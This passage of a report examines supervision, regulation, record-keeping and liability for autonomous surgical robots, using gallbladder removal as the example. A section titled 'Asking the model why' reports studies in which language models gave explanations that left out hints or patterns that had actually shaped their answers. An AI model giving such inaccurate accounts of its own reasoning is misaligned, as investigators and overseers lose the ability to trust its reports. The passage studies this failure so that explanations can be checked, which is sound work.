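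Somebody has to define those steps in advance, because software cannot yet identify them reliably during the operation. The recognition program that Younis and colleagues trained on their own videos scored 25.7% on a measure that gives rare and common actions equal weight. It recognised frequent actions well but many infrequent ones badly, and it would have to recognise an unusual cut before it could request approval for it. Younis and colleagues consider such programs unready for clinical use.

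In the third form, the robot works while a surgeon watches with a stop control. This adds no time, and the surgeon can respond to problems that nobody listed beforehand. However, the robot carries on unless she stops it, even if she looks away for a moment, whereas a robot that needs approval for each cut would wait. The forms can also be combined, as in the rabbit study, where a surgeon set the surgical phase and could retake control at any moment.

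### What to approve when removing a gallbladder

For gallbladder removal, the best arrangement is to require human approval before each irreversible step and have a surgeon watch between them. No trial has tested the division below, but it is based on how the operation goes wrong.

| Step | Approval | What the surgeon must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and lift | None for each grasp, within a force limit | The direction of pull, because pulling can line up the two ducts |
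| Clear the tissue around the duct and artery | One small area at a time | The area outlined on the live image, with landmarks on the liver |
| Clip the duct; clip the artery | Separately, before the first clip on each | The critical view of safety from both sides, and a dye image or X-ray of the ducts if available |
| Cut the duct; cut the artery | Separately | Every clip reaching right across, and the tips of both blades with nothing behind them |
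| Free the gallbladder from the liver | Once, and again after bleeding or a tear | The layer to follow and how far the instrument may stray from it |
| Take the gallbladder out | Once | The whole specimen, with no other structure attached |

Placing clips needs approval, even though a surgeon can often remove them. This approval matters more than the later approval to cut, because once three clips are on a tube, everyone in the room tends to treat it as the cystic duct and approving the cut becomes a formality.

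How the robot requests approval also matters. If the screen shows a tube coloured green with the words "Cut cystic duct?", the surgeon can agree without looking closely. It would be better to show the plain image and have her touch the cystic duct. The robot would then compare her choice with its own and stop if they differed. This takes a few seconds longer, but she cannot reliably pick the right tube without paying attention. It still fails if the same illusion leads both to misidentify the duct, which is why the table requires dye or an X-ray.

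### Stopping the robot in time

A tip moving at 10 mm per second reaches a structure 5 mm away in half a second. The surgeon does not have all of that time to react, because the arm takes a while to obey. In the rabbit study, the researchers measured a delay of 0.085 seconds before the arm responded to a command and a further lag of about 0.205 seconds as it caught up. If $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the surgeon's reaction time and $t_s$ the arm's total lag, the tip travels

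$s \approx v(t_r + t_s)$

before it stops. With $t_s = 0.29$ seconds, it covers 2.9 mm after she presses the control, so she has to press within 0.21 seconds. A dedicated brake might be faster than an ordinary movement command, but even with an instant stop she would have only half a second.

| Surgeon's reaction | Reaction time | Distance travelled at 10 mm/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 5 mm |
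|---|---|---|---|
| Foot on the pedal, waiting for a known signal | 0.25 s | 5.4 mm | 9.3 mm/s |
| Has to notice and judge something unexpected | 1 s | 12.9 mm | 3.9 mm/s |
| Average takeover in driving studies | 2.7 s | 29.9 mm | 1.7 mm/s |

The first two reaction times are illustrations. The third comes from *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines 129 studies of people taking back control of automated cars, mostly in simulators. No comparable measurement seems to exist for surgeons supervising a robot that cuts. Surgeons may react faster than the drivers did, because they should already be looking at the tissue, while many of the drivers had been reading or playing a game and needed time to look up. But surgeons may also react more slowly, because the drivers usually got a warning and a robot that has mistaken one duct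 for another gives none.

Robots can also move much faster than 10 mm per second. The controller in the rabbit study allowed 50 mm per second, at which the tip covers 5 mm in a tenth of a second, too fast for any surgeon to see the movement start and stop it. The speed limit near a forbidden region gives the surgeon more time. With the error and delay assumed in the earlier example, a tip that starts 5 mm from the common bile duct takes about 1.4 seconds to come within 2 mm of it, compared with 0.3 seconds at a steady 10 mm per second. An alert surgeon could use the extra second to stop the robot, provided the forbidden region is around the correct duct.

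Stopping the robot is also easier than taking over from it. The surgeon can stop it by lifting a foot or pressing a button, but to continue the operation she has to work out what it was doing. On a da Vinci console, she also has to align the hand controls with the instruments before they will move with her hands. If an artery is bleeding, how quickly she can take over matters more than how quickly she can stop the robot.

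Thompson and colleagues argue that a person who must decide when to intervene has to watch the robot constantly and predict what it will do next. Their experiment, the most relevant one in surgery, avoids part of this problem by having the robot ask for help. In their test of the position threshold, the person who took over always completed the task. This is encouraging, but the test used pieces of chicken and beef, which do not bleed, so it could not show whether a delay in taking over would harm a bleeding patient.

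### Attention and over-reliance

Time pressure explains only some failures of supervision. The robot in the earlier gallbladder example takes minutes to clip and cut the wrong duct, so a surgeon who recognised the mistake could easily stop the robot. She may miss it because she has stopped checking, or because the robot's choice looks right to her.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on the first problem. People without pilot training flew a simple simulator by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. They noticed only about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People with no other task noticed far more. A surgeon supervising a robot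 should therefore have no other task, and certainly no other patient, though this would remove much of the saving in surgeons' time that makes autonomy attractive.

Over-reliance also affects experts who examine the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers gave the correct assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists did not face the time pressure of an operation, but they were reading still images, and a surgeon who has handled the tissue may be harder to mislead.

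Safety depends heavily on how often the surgeon rejects the robot's mistakes, as a rough calculation shows. If a robot proposes cutting the wrong duct in one operation in 300 and the surgeon rejects nine out of ten of those proposals, a wrong cut happens once in 3,000 operations, far less often than with human surgeons today. If she rejects only a quarter of them, it happens once in 400, which is no better than human surgeons do now. In Way and colleagues' study of bile duct injuries, surgeons finished three-quarters of the operations without suspecting an injury. They had made the mistake themselves, so a surgeon supervising a robot might do better, but nobody has measured how much.

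### A safeguard or someone to blame

Supporters of human supervision can point to the da Vinci surgical robot, whose malfunctions rarely injure anyone, probably in part because a surgeon is there to take over. People also notice things that engineers didn't anticipate, such as a smell of burning or an unexpected lump on the liver. Only a person can weigh a new finding against what the patient said she wanted. It would be reckless to give up human supervision of a machine that has never operated on a human being.

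The classic objection, made by Bainbridge in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to monitor the machine and step in when it fails, which is usually when the task is hardest. Elish adds in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nominally in charge may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A surgeon who has 0.21 seconds to stop an arm is in this position, and the public may well blame her anyway.

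Whether supervision can prevent a wrong cut depends on what the surgeon is asked to do. A surgeon who identifies the duct on a still image, with a second type of evidence and no time limit, can prevent one, but a surgeon who only watches a fast instrument and presses a stop button can prevent little beyond slow, visible errors. A hospital can test its supervision by staging robot errors on a simulator and counting how many its surgeons stop before the instrument touches tissue. If they stop few, the hospital should slow the robot down or stop using it for that task, because telling surgeons to concentrate harder will not shorten their reaction times.

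### Keeping the skill to take over

The more a robot does, the less practice its supervisor gets. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports early signs that doctors can lose skill quickly when software assists them. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. When experienced doctors there worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The drop of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, although the study was not randomised and the patients or the workload may have changed.

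Airline pilots offer a clue to which skills fade first when automation takes over. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact even if they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed. If surgeons are similar, a supervisor who has watched a robot for years might still stitch neatly but be slow to see that the ducts are not where she thinks they are, which would be the more serious loss.

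Ordinary work will not give a surgeon enough practice at taking over. If one operation in 300 needs a takeover because of a wrong duct, a surgeon who supervises 100 a year will face one about every three years. She therefore needs to practise on a simulator, with staged failures at moments she cannot predict. Some should be obvious, such as a jumping arm or a torn artery. Others should show the robot working smoothly and competently on the wrong duct, because training only on mechanical faults would teach her to trust the robot whenever it moves well.

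The surgeon also has to keep removing gallbladders herself, including inflamed ones. A hospital would naturally give the easy cases to the robot and leave the hard ones to surgeons. Experienced surgeons would then get plenty of practice on difficult cases, but trainees would lose the simple operations on which they learn. When ROBODOC knee replacements were abandoned partway, somebody in the room could finish milling the bone by hand. A hospital that wants to rely on surgeons to take over from robots in 20 years has to reserve some easy operations for people now.

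## Approval, incident reporting and records

The maker of a cutting robot has to satisfy a regulator before a hospital can buy it. The US regulator mostly compares a new robot with older ones. In Europe, the maker has to meet general requirements for medical devices, and the EU is adding duties specific to AI. If the robot later cuts the wrong tissue, someone may have to report it, and the chance of finding out why depends largely on what the robot recorded.

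### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and surgical robots have so far been in class II, moderate risk. The usual route to market for a class II device is the 510(k), named after a section of US device law. The maker has to show that the robot is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and tests, often only laboratory ones, must show that the new robot is as safe and effective as the predicate.

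A maker that can't find a predicate can use the De Novo route if its device's risk is low or moderate. The FDA then assesses the device's risks afresh and usually sets special controls, such as particular tests, for every later device of that type. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for others. AquaBeam's maker used this route in 2017.

Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, require premarket approval. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. A comparison with an older machine is not enough.

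*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in the FDA's records from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo.

| Level of autonomy | Robots | Robots with clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | – |

The three robots at level 3, the most autonomous on the American market, mill bone, take samples of the prostate and harvest hair follicles. The FDA cleared all three through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one, called its predicate. All three had clinical data, unlike most of the robots at level 1. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each robot differs only a little from its predicate, but after several clearances the newest does things that the first never did.

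They also found that the FDA documents for two robots mentioned machine learning, but the FDA summaries for three others did not, although the makers advertised it. They did not investigate why. The summaries are short and may omit it, so a surgeon cannot tell from one whether a trained model helps to control the robot.

The FDA has not publicly settled which regulatory route would apply to a learned policy that chooses where to cut. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will need premarket approval, and worry that the cost would keep small companies out. For a robot like SRT-H, that cost seems justified. Its nearest predicate would be a machine such as TSolution One, and SRT-H's lack of a plan that a surgeon can inspect surely raises a new kind of safety question.

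Tying the approval route to the level of autonomy alone would be unwise, because experts grade the same robot differently. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, puts it at level 4. If premarket approval were compulsory from level 4, a maker would have an incentive to argue for level 3. A more useful test would be whether a person can check the exact cut beforehand and whether a wrong cut can be repaired.

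### Software that changes after approval

A company will want to retrain a learned policy as it collects data from more operations. Normally it needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies that use such plans for AI to describe each intended change, set out a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

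A maker might get advance approval to retrain a gallbladder policy on more inflamed organs if the new version passes tests set out in the plan. Teaching the robot to take liver samples would need a new submission. If the plan's tests used only recordings, they could make a more dangerous robot look like an improvement, as the rabbit study's simulations suggest.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the rest of an AI-enabled device's life cycle. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report performance across patient groups, explain what users will see, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. Such guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from it should expect questions. Neither document deals specifically with robots that cut tissue.

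### Device law and AI law in Europe

To satisfy the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a maker must compile technical documents and a clinical evaluation, which a notified body checks unless the device is in the lowest risk class. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities authorise to assess products. Powered surgical tools are usually in one of the two middle classes, but the MDR's Rule 22 puts a treatment device in the highest class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. A robot that decides from a camera image where to cut arguably fits this rule, though its maker could reply that recognising a duct is not a diagnosis. If the robot were in the highest class, its maker would normally have to run a clinical investigation.

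The EU's AI Act applies in addition to the MDR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the MDR requires a notified body to check that device. A learned policy that controls cutting would clearly qualify. A robot that only follows a fixed milling path may fall outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers its outputs from its inputs.

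Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it safely. The Act sets no reaction time, but it would be hard to call oversight effective if the arm moved too fast for the surgeon to stop it. The Act also doesn't require a second person to confirm a cut. Its rule that two people must verify certain identifications, included in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, applies only to biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces.

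Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system once it is in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The article does not list video, motor commands or a surgeon's approvals, so a maker could plausibly comply with a log that lacks the detail needed to explain a wrong cut.

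### Which date applies

These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them until 2 August 2028 for already regulated products, which include medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

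Robots already on sale by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, or whether retraining a robot's control policy is a significant design change.

The Commission could also narrow these duties before they apply. By August 2027 it must specify where manufacturers may skip a requirement of the AI Act because device law already gives equal protection. The requirements it can limit include oversight and logging. The MDR imposes no general duty to keep automatic logs, so the Commission has little basis for dropping the AI Act's logging requirement.

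The Commission proposed a separate reform of device law in December 2025, after an evaluation found that the current rules caused unnecessary costs and bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that under the reform, the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Omnibus made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

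On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements by 28 votes to three, with six abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write AI rules tailored to medical devices, and wants hospitals to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December and then negotiate with the Council. Until a reform passes, 2 August 2028 remains the date to plan for.

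In Great Britain, manufacturers follow the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU, and the MHRA also accepts many devices that have passed the EU's checks. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

### What the technical standards require

Device laws set broad goals, and technical standards describe accepted ways of meeting them. A manufacturer can usually choose another way, but regulators accept compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a device meets the goals the standard covers.

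ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, requires the maker to list the ways its device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and reduce the risks that exceed its own limits. The maker has to try a safer design first, then protective measures such as an interlock, and only then warnings in the manual. After launch, it must keep collecting information and revise its estimates. The standard does not fix an acceptable rate of wrong cuts, so two makers could follow it faithfully and set very different limits.

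IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotic surgical equipment to the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. A robot must remain acceptably safe after any single fault, such as a failed sensor. The maker also has to identify the robot's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk, and show that the robot maintains them. These requirements address sudden arm movements well but do much less to prevent the robot from misidentifying a duct, which can happen when no part has failed.

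IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on autonomy but sets no requirements. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes how the guidance divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With TSolution One, the software helps to generate the milling plan, the surgeon selects it and the robot executes it. SRT-H generates and selects each movement itself. Listing the functions is more informative than giving a single level of autonomy because it shows that the machine, rather than a person, now selects the cut.

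None of these laws or standards expressly requires proof that a robot stays within its authorised scope. The nearest concept is intended use, which describes a type of operation and a group of patients, such as gallbladder removal in adults, but not what an individual patient agreed to. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A premature cut through the correct duct may cause no such harm, but a careful maker would still treat it as a warning, since the next one might be through the wrong duct.

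Regulators could ask for such proof under existing law, and part of it would be inexpensive to produce. Bench tests cannot show that the surgeon and the robot will pick the right duct, but they can check, without a patient or an animal, the component that withholds power from the instrument until the surgeon approves. Engineers could have the planner request a cut 30,000 times while permission is withheld, in every combination of restarts, lost messages and broken wires they can think of. If the instrument never received power, the failure rate under those conditions would very probably be below 1 in 10,000.

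### Who has to report a wrong cut

Most reporting duties fall on the maker, which may learn of an accident only if the hospital tells it.

| Place | Who reports to whom | What | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maker to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
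| United States | Hospital to the FDA and the maker | Deaths | 10 working days |
| United States | Hospital to the maker | Serious injuries | 10 working days |
| EU | Maker to the national authority | Serious incidents, including those that might have caused serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; two for a serious threat to public health |
| Great Britain | Maker to the MHRA | Serious incidents | Same limits as the EU, since June 2025 |

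In the EU, each country decides whether hospitals must report as well. The AI Act adds little, because its duty to report serious incidents involving medical devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Physical injuries are reported under the MDR.

US rules require hospitals to report any serious injury to which a device may have contributed, and they expressly include user error. They would therefore apply if a robot cut the common bile duct after the surgeon had approved the cut, although staff might see no reason to report what they consider a complication or the surgeon's mistake. The hospital would have ten working days to tell the maker, which normally has another 30 days to tell the FDA. The FDA might first hear of the injury about six weeks after the operation, and other hospitals could be using the same model version in the meantime.

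A premature but harmless cut is less likely to be reported. A maker that knows about the cut may have to report it as a malfunction, but American hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If the robot proposes cutting the wrong duct and the surgeon refuses, there is usually nothing to report, but these refusals are the best measure of how often patients depend on the surgeon's attention. Makers should publish the number of refusals together with the number of operations, which is missing from the FDA's database and is needed to calculate rates.

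### What the robot needs to record

To find the cause of a wrong cut, an investigator has to compare what people allowed, what the software decided and what the instrument did. That takes at least the following records:

- the loaded plan and authorised scope, with the patient's identity
- the version of the model and of the control software
- the camera video, and the picture on the surgeon's screen with any coloured labels
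- the policy's outputs and the commands to each motor
- the measured movement of the joints, the force and the electric current
- every approval, refusal, correction and takeover, with the wording of the request

The surgeon's screen needs to be recorded as well as the plain camera video, which does not show the labels added on screen. If the wrong duct had a green label, that may explain why the surgeon approved the step.

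Video alone is also too slow to capture some faults. RAVEN II's joints complete most of a sudden jump in 9 to 26 milliseconds, but a camera recording 25 frames a second takes a picture only every 40 milliseconds, so the jump could fall between two frames. The system therefore needs to record motor and joint data every millisecond. Storage is no serious obstacle. Recording four values for each of 14 joints, at four bytes per value, would take about 0.8 gigabytes an hour, and three cameras at ten megabits per second each would add 13.5 gigabytes an hour.

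All the records must be timed by synchronised clocks. Suppose the console logs an approval at 10:41:07.3 and the robot logs the cut at 10:41:07.1. If the two clocks can differ by half a second, nobody can tell whether the cut came before the approval. Ordinary network equipment can keep clocks within a few milliseconds of each other if somebody sets it up and checks it before the operation.

The recorder should also run separately from the control software, with its own power supply. When Alemzadeh and colleagues put faults into RAVEN II, the system often crashed before it had properly recorded the effect. A recorder that stops with the robot is likely to lose the data investigators need most.

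It would help if software could turn these records into a readable account of the operation. Younis and colleagues used a suitable format, in which each entry gives the person acting, the instrument, the action, the target and the time. For example, one entry records the surgeon's left hand using a grasper to hold the gallbladder from 14:47.5 to 14:49. But one student labelled the videos by hand, and the team revised its labelling rules 11 times. Their recognition program is still too unreliable to do the labelling. For now, an automatic summary can help an investigator find the right minute, but the original recordings must serve as the evidence.

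### One injury with four causes

In each of four hypothetical operations, the patient has agreed only to the removal of her gallbladder, and the robot cuts her common bile duct. The records differ from one operation to the next.

| Record | Wrong plan | Misidentified duct | Motor fault | Mistaken approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient named in the plan | Somebody else | This patient | This patient | This patient |
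| Structure to cut, according to the plan | Common bile duct, to remove stones | Cystic duct | Cystic duct | Cystic duct |
| Robot's label for the tube it chose | Common bile duct | Cystic duct, 94% confidence | Cystic duct, 94% confidence | Cystic duct, 52% confidence, with a warning |
| Surgeon's approval | Pressed "next planned step" after 6 s | Touched the same tube on the plain image after 6 s | Touched the same tube on the plain image after 6 s | Pressed "approve" 0.4 s after the warning |
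| Where the software sent the blades | Common bile duct | Common bile duct | Cystic duct | Common bile duct |
| Where the blades closed | As commanded | As commanded | 8 mm away, on the common bile duct | As commanded |

Independent reviewers have to fill in the last two rows, using the video together with X-rays or the findings of the repair operation, because the robot's own label doesn't prove which tube it cut.

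Anyone who compares the name in the first row with the patient's wristband can see that the plan was the wrong one. The robot identified the duct correctly and cut exactly where the plan specified.

The misidentified duct is the hardest error to detect. The log shows a correct plan, high confidence from the robot's software, the surgeon's agreement and blade movements that matched the software's commands. Without the video and the X-ray, it would look the same as the log of a perfect operation.

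A motor fault makes the robot's real position differ from the commanded one. If the robot had stored only its final position, an investigator would see that the blades were on the common bile duct and might blame the control policy rather than the motor. The joint sensors can miss an error caused by a worn cable, so the video has to show where the tip was.

Response time can help identify a mistaken approval. Noticing and judging something unexpected takes perhaps a second, so a surgeon who answers a warning in 0.4 seconds has probably not read it. This is strong evidence but not proof, because she may have examined the duct for a minute before the warning appeared. Video of her screen and of the preceding minute would help investigators decide whether she had.

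Real accidents often have more than one of these causes. In the wrong-plan case, the surgeon also approved a step that the screen did not name. An investigator who stopped at the first mistake would fix how plans are loaded, but surgeons could still approve the next step without the screen naming it.

### Asking the model why

If a language model directed the robot, investigators could ask it why it cut the tube, and the reply might be that only one duct entered the gallbladder. The model would generate that reply as new text in response to the question, so it may have little to do with the computation that led to the cut.

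Experiments on language models support this doubt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their justifications almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested newer models by adding hints to the questions. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These were written tests on models that have since been replaced. A surgical system might do better, but someone would have to show that before an investigator relied on its explanations.

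SRT-H offers even less. It can produce the instruction to clip the left tube, but it has no way of giving a reason.

Replaying the decision is a better test. An investigator can feed the recorded images into the same version of the model, see whether it chooses the same tube, and then change one thing at a time. If removing the clip applier from the image moves the label to another tube, the model was probably relying on the instrument instead of the anatomy. Some policies, like the one in the rabbit study, start from random numbers and can give different outputs for the same image, so the recorder has to save those numbers too.

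Surgeons' accounts have similar limits, because a surgeon who never suspected an injury, as in most of Way and colleagues' cases, will honestly describe a normal operation.

### Recorders in the operating theatre

Some hospitals already record whole operations. The best-known system, the OR Black Box from Toronto, synchronises video of the room and the inside of the patient with sound and vital signs. *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) examined 132 keyhole operations at one hospital. Reviewers counted a median of 20 errors, eight events (slips that could have led to an injury) and 138 distracting sounds per operation. Most were far too minor for anyone to report, so an adverse event database would contain almost none of them.

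The study shows that reviewers can extract detailed evidence from synchronised recordings, and that a normal operation contains many small departures from the ideal. Investigators therefore also need recordings of uneventful operations, or they may blame an injury on a clumsy movement that routinely happens without harm. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that recording makes surgery safer.

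Surgeons' written notes are a poor substitute for recordings. In *Operative notes do not reflect reality in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Wauben, van Grevenstein and colleagues (2011) compared surgeons' notes with videos of gallbladder removals. A theatre recorder would still give an incomplete record of an autonomous robot's operation unless it also received the robot's commands and model outputs.

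### Who holds the data

No single party normally has all the evidence. The hospital has the patient's notes, the consent form and any video it chose to save. The robot's technical logs are often in the maker's own format, and the hospital may need the maker's engineers to read them. The company whose product is under suspicion then interprets the main evidence, perhaps honestly, but nobody outside the company can check its interpretation.

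The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The user of a surgical robot would normally be the hospital. The right covers raw measurements more clearly than information that the maker's software has derived from them. A hospital might therefore obtain the robot's joint angles but have to argue for access to the software's identification of tissue, such as "cystic duct, 94%". Patients can request their own personal data under privacy law, though they would need an expert to interpret a file of motor currents. Whether a court can order a maker to hand over data that these rights don't cover depends on the law of evidence.

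Under the AI Act, makers and hospitals will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, because a burnt bile duct can narrow slowly and cause symptoms months or years later. Within days of an operation, a software update can also replace the model that made the cut. After any suspected wrong cut, the hospital should stop updates to that robot, copy its records and have someone other than the maker hold the copy. For routine operations, it would be sensible to keep the records at least until the patient can no longer bring a claim.

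## Who is liable

If a robot cuts the wrong duct, the patient can sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, but must prove something different against each. No one has yet reported a learned policy cutting tissue in a human patient, so lawyers have to reason from cases about surgeon-controlled robots and other medical devices.

### The surgeon

Battery rarely fits a robot's mistake, so a patient who sues the surgeon normally claims negligence, which American lawyers call malpractice when the defendant is a doctor. She has to prove that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon and that this caused her injury. She will almost always need another surgeon to testify as an expert.

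The usual defence is that bile duct injury is a known complication that careful surgeons also cause. A surgeon supervising a robot could add that there was no realistic chance to stop it, but this argument may fail. Pai and colleagues write that courts have mostly treated robots as the surgeon's tools and have expected surgeons to check what the robots propose. Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery*, argue that surgeons cannot delegate their liability to an automated system and must be able to finish the operation without it.

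Holding the surgeon liable is fair for a da Vinci robot, because the surgeon controls its every movement. For an autonomous robot, the surgeon's liability should depend on whether a competent surgeon could have prevented the cut. If a hospital staged the same error on a simulator and nine out of ten surgeons missed it, it would be hard to call the surgeon negligent for missing it.

The surgeon may still have been careless earlier, for example by using the robot on an unsuitable patient. Justice Owens's 2017 opinion for the Washington Supreme Court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* describes such a dispute. In 2008 a surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 of these operations as open surgery, but this was his first robotic one without an experienced colleague supervising. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass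 index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had already had three such surgeries, and the surgeon did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. Afterwards he was incontinent and could not walk unaided, and he died about four years later. A urologist who testified for Intuitive called the surgeon negligent, but the surgeon had settled before the trial, so no court ruled on his liability.

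### The hospital

A hospital can be liable for its own mistakes, and it normally has to pay for the negligence of its employees. Many American surgeons are independent, however, so their hospitals can deny responsibility for them. A patient may still win if the hospital presented the surgeon as its own.

To prove that the hospital itself was negligent, the patient has to show that it failed in a duty, such as training staff or maintaining equipment, and that this failure led to her injury. The hospital will usually reply that the surgeon made the medical decisions. In Washington this is only a partial defence, because hospitals there have their own duty to ensure that their surgeons are competent. Taylor's hospital let surgeons use the da Vinci alone after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts at the trial said that surgeons become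 confident with the machine only after 150 to 250 operations. No comparable figures exist for supervising an autonomous robot, so a hospital would need results from its own simulator to defend its training.

Some faults are clearly the hospital's responsibility. Esposito and colleagues reported seven technical problems in 205 robotic operations on children, none of which caused an injury. In two, someone accidentally disconnected an exposed power cable and the robot shut down. At 11 of 14 Italian centres, children's surgeons share the robot with adult surgery. The adult department usually sets up and maintains the robot, so the surgeon at the console may have no control over where the cables are placed.

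A patient in the United States generally can't hold a hospital liable just because its robot was defective. Most courts treat a hospital as providing a service rather than selling a product, so the patient has to show that the hospital was careless.

### The manufacturer in the United States

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may be liable if a robot differs from its design (a manufacturing defect) or if the design itself is unsafe (a design defect). If every copy of a learned policy would misidentify the same duct, the defect is in the design. Many states then require the patient to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, such as one with a separate component that withholds power from the instrument until the surgeon approves the cut. The manufacturer might answer that the surgeon would have approved the cut anyway.

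A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Makers of medical devices usually rely on the learned intermediary rule, under which a company fulfils its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell them. In Taylor's case the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court set the verdict aside because the trial judge had failed to tell the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital.

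The state's product liability law requires adequate warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the robot. Owens added that a hospital needs to know a robot's dangers to decide how much training to require, just as both an airline and its pilots need the aircraft manual. The court also held that the new jury should decide whether the warnings were adequate, regardless of whether Intuitive had been careless. But it let the jury consider whether the surgeon's negligence had broken the causal link between any failure to warn and the injury. The ruling gave Taylor's widow a new trial but did not find Intuitive liable.

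*Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it an outlier that courts elsewhere are unlikely to follow. That forecast is plausible because the court relied heavily on the wording of Washington law. But the practical argument for warning the hospital is stronger for autonomous robots than it was for the da Vinci. If a maker discovers that one version of its policy confuses two ducts, a warning to individual surgeons may never reach the people who install the software.

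The two patients' lawsuits over TruDi, the sinus navigation system, may show what American courts expect of medical software that contains machine learning.

### When federal law blocks the claim

An American patient with a good claim under state law may still lose because of federal pre-emption. Congress has barred states from departing from or adding to federal safety requirements for medical devices, and a successful lawsuit can count as a state requirement. Whether it does depends largely on how the device reached the market.

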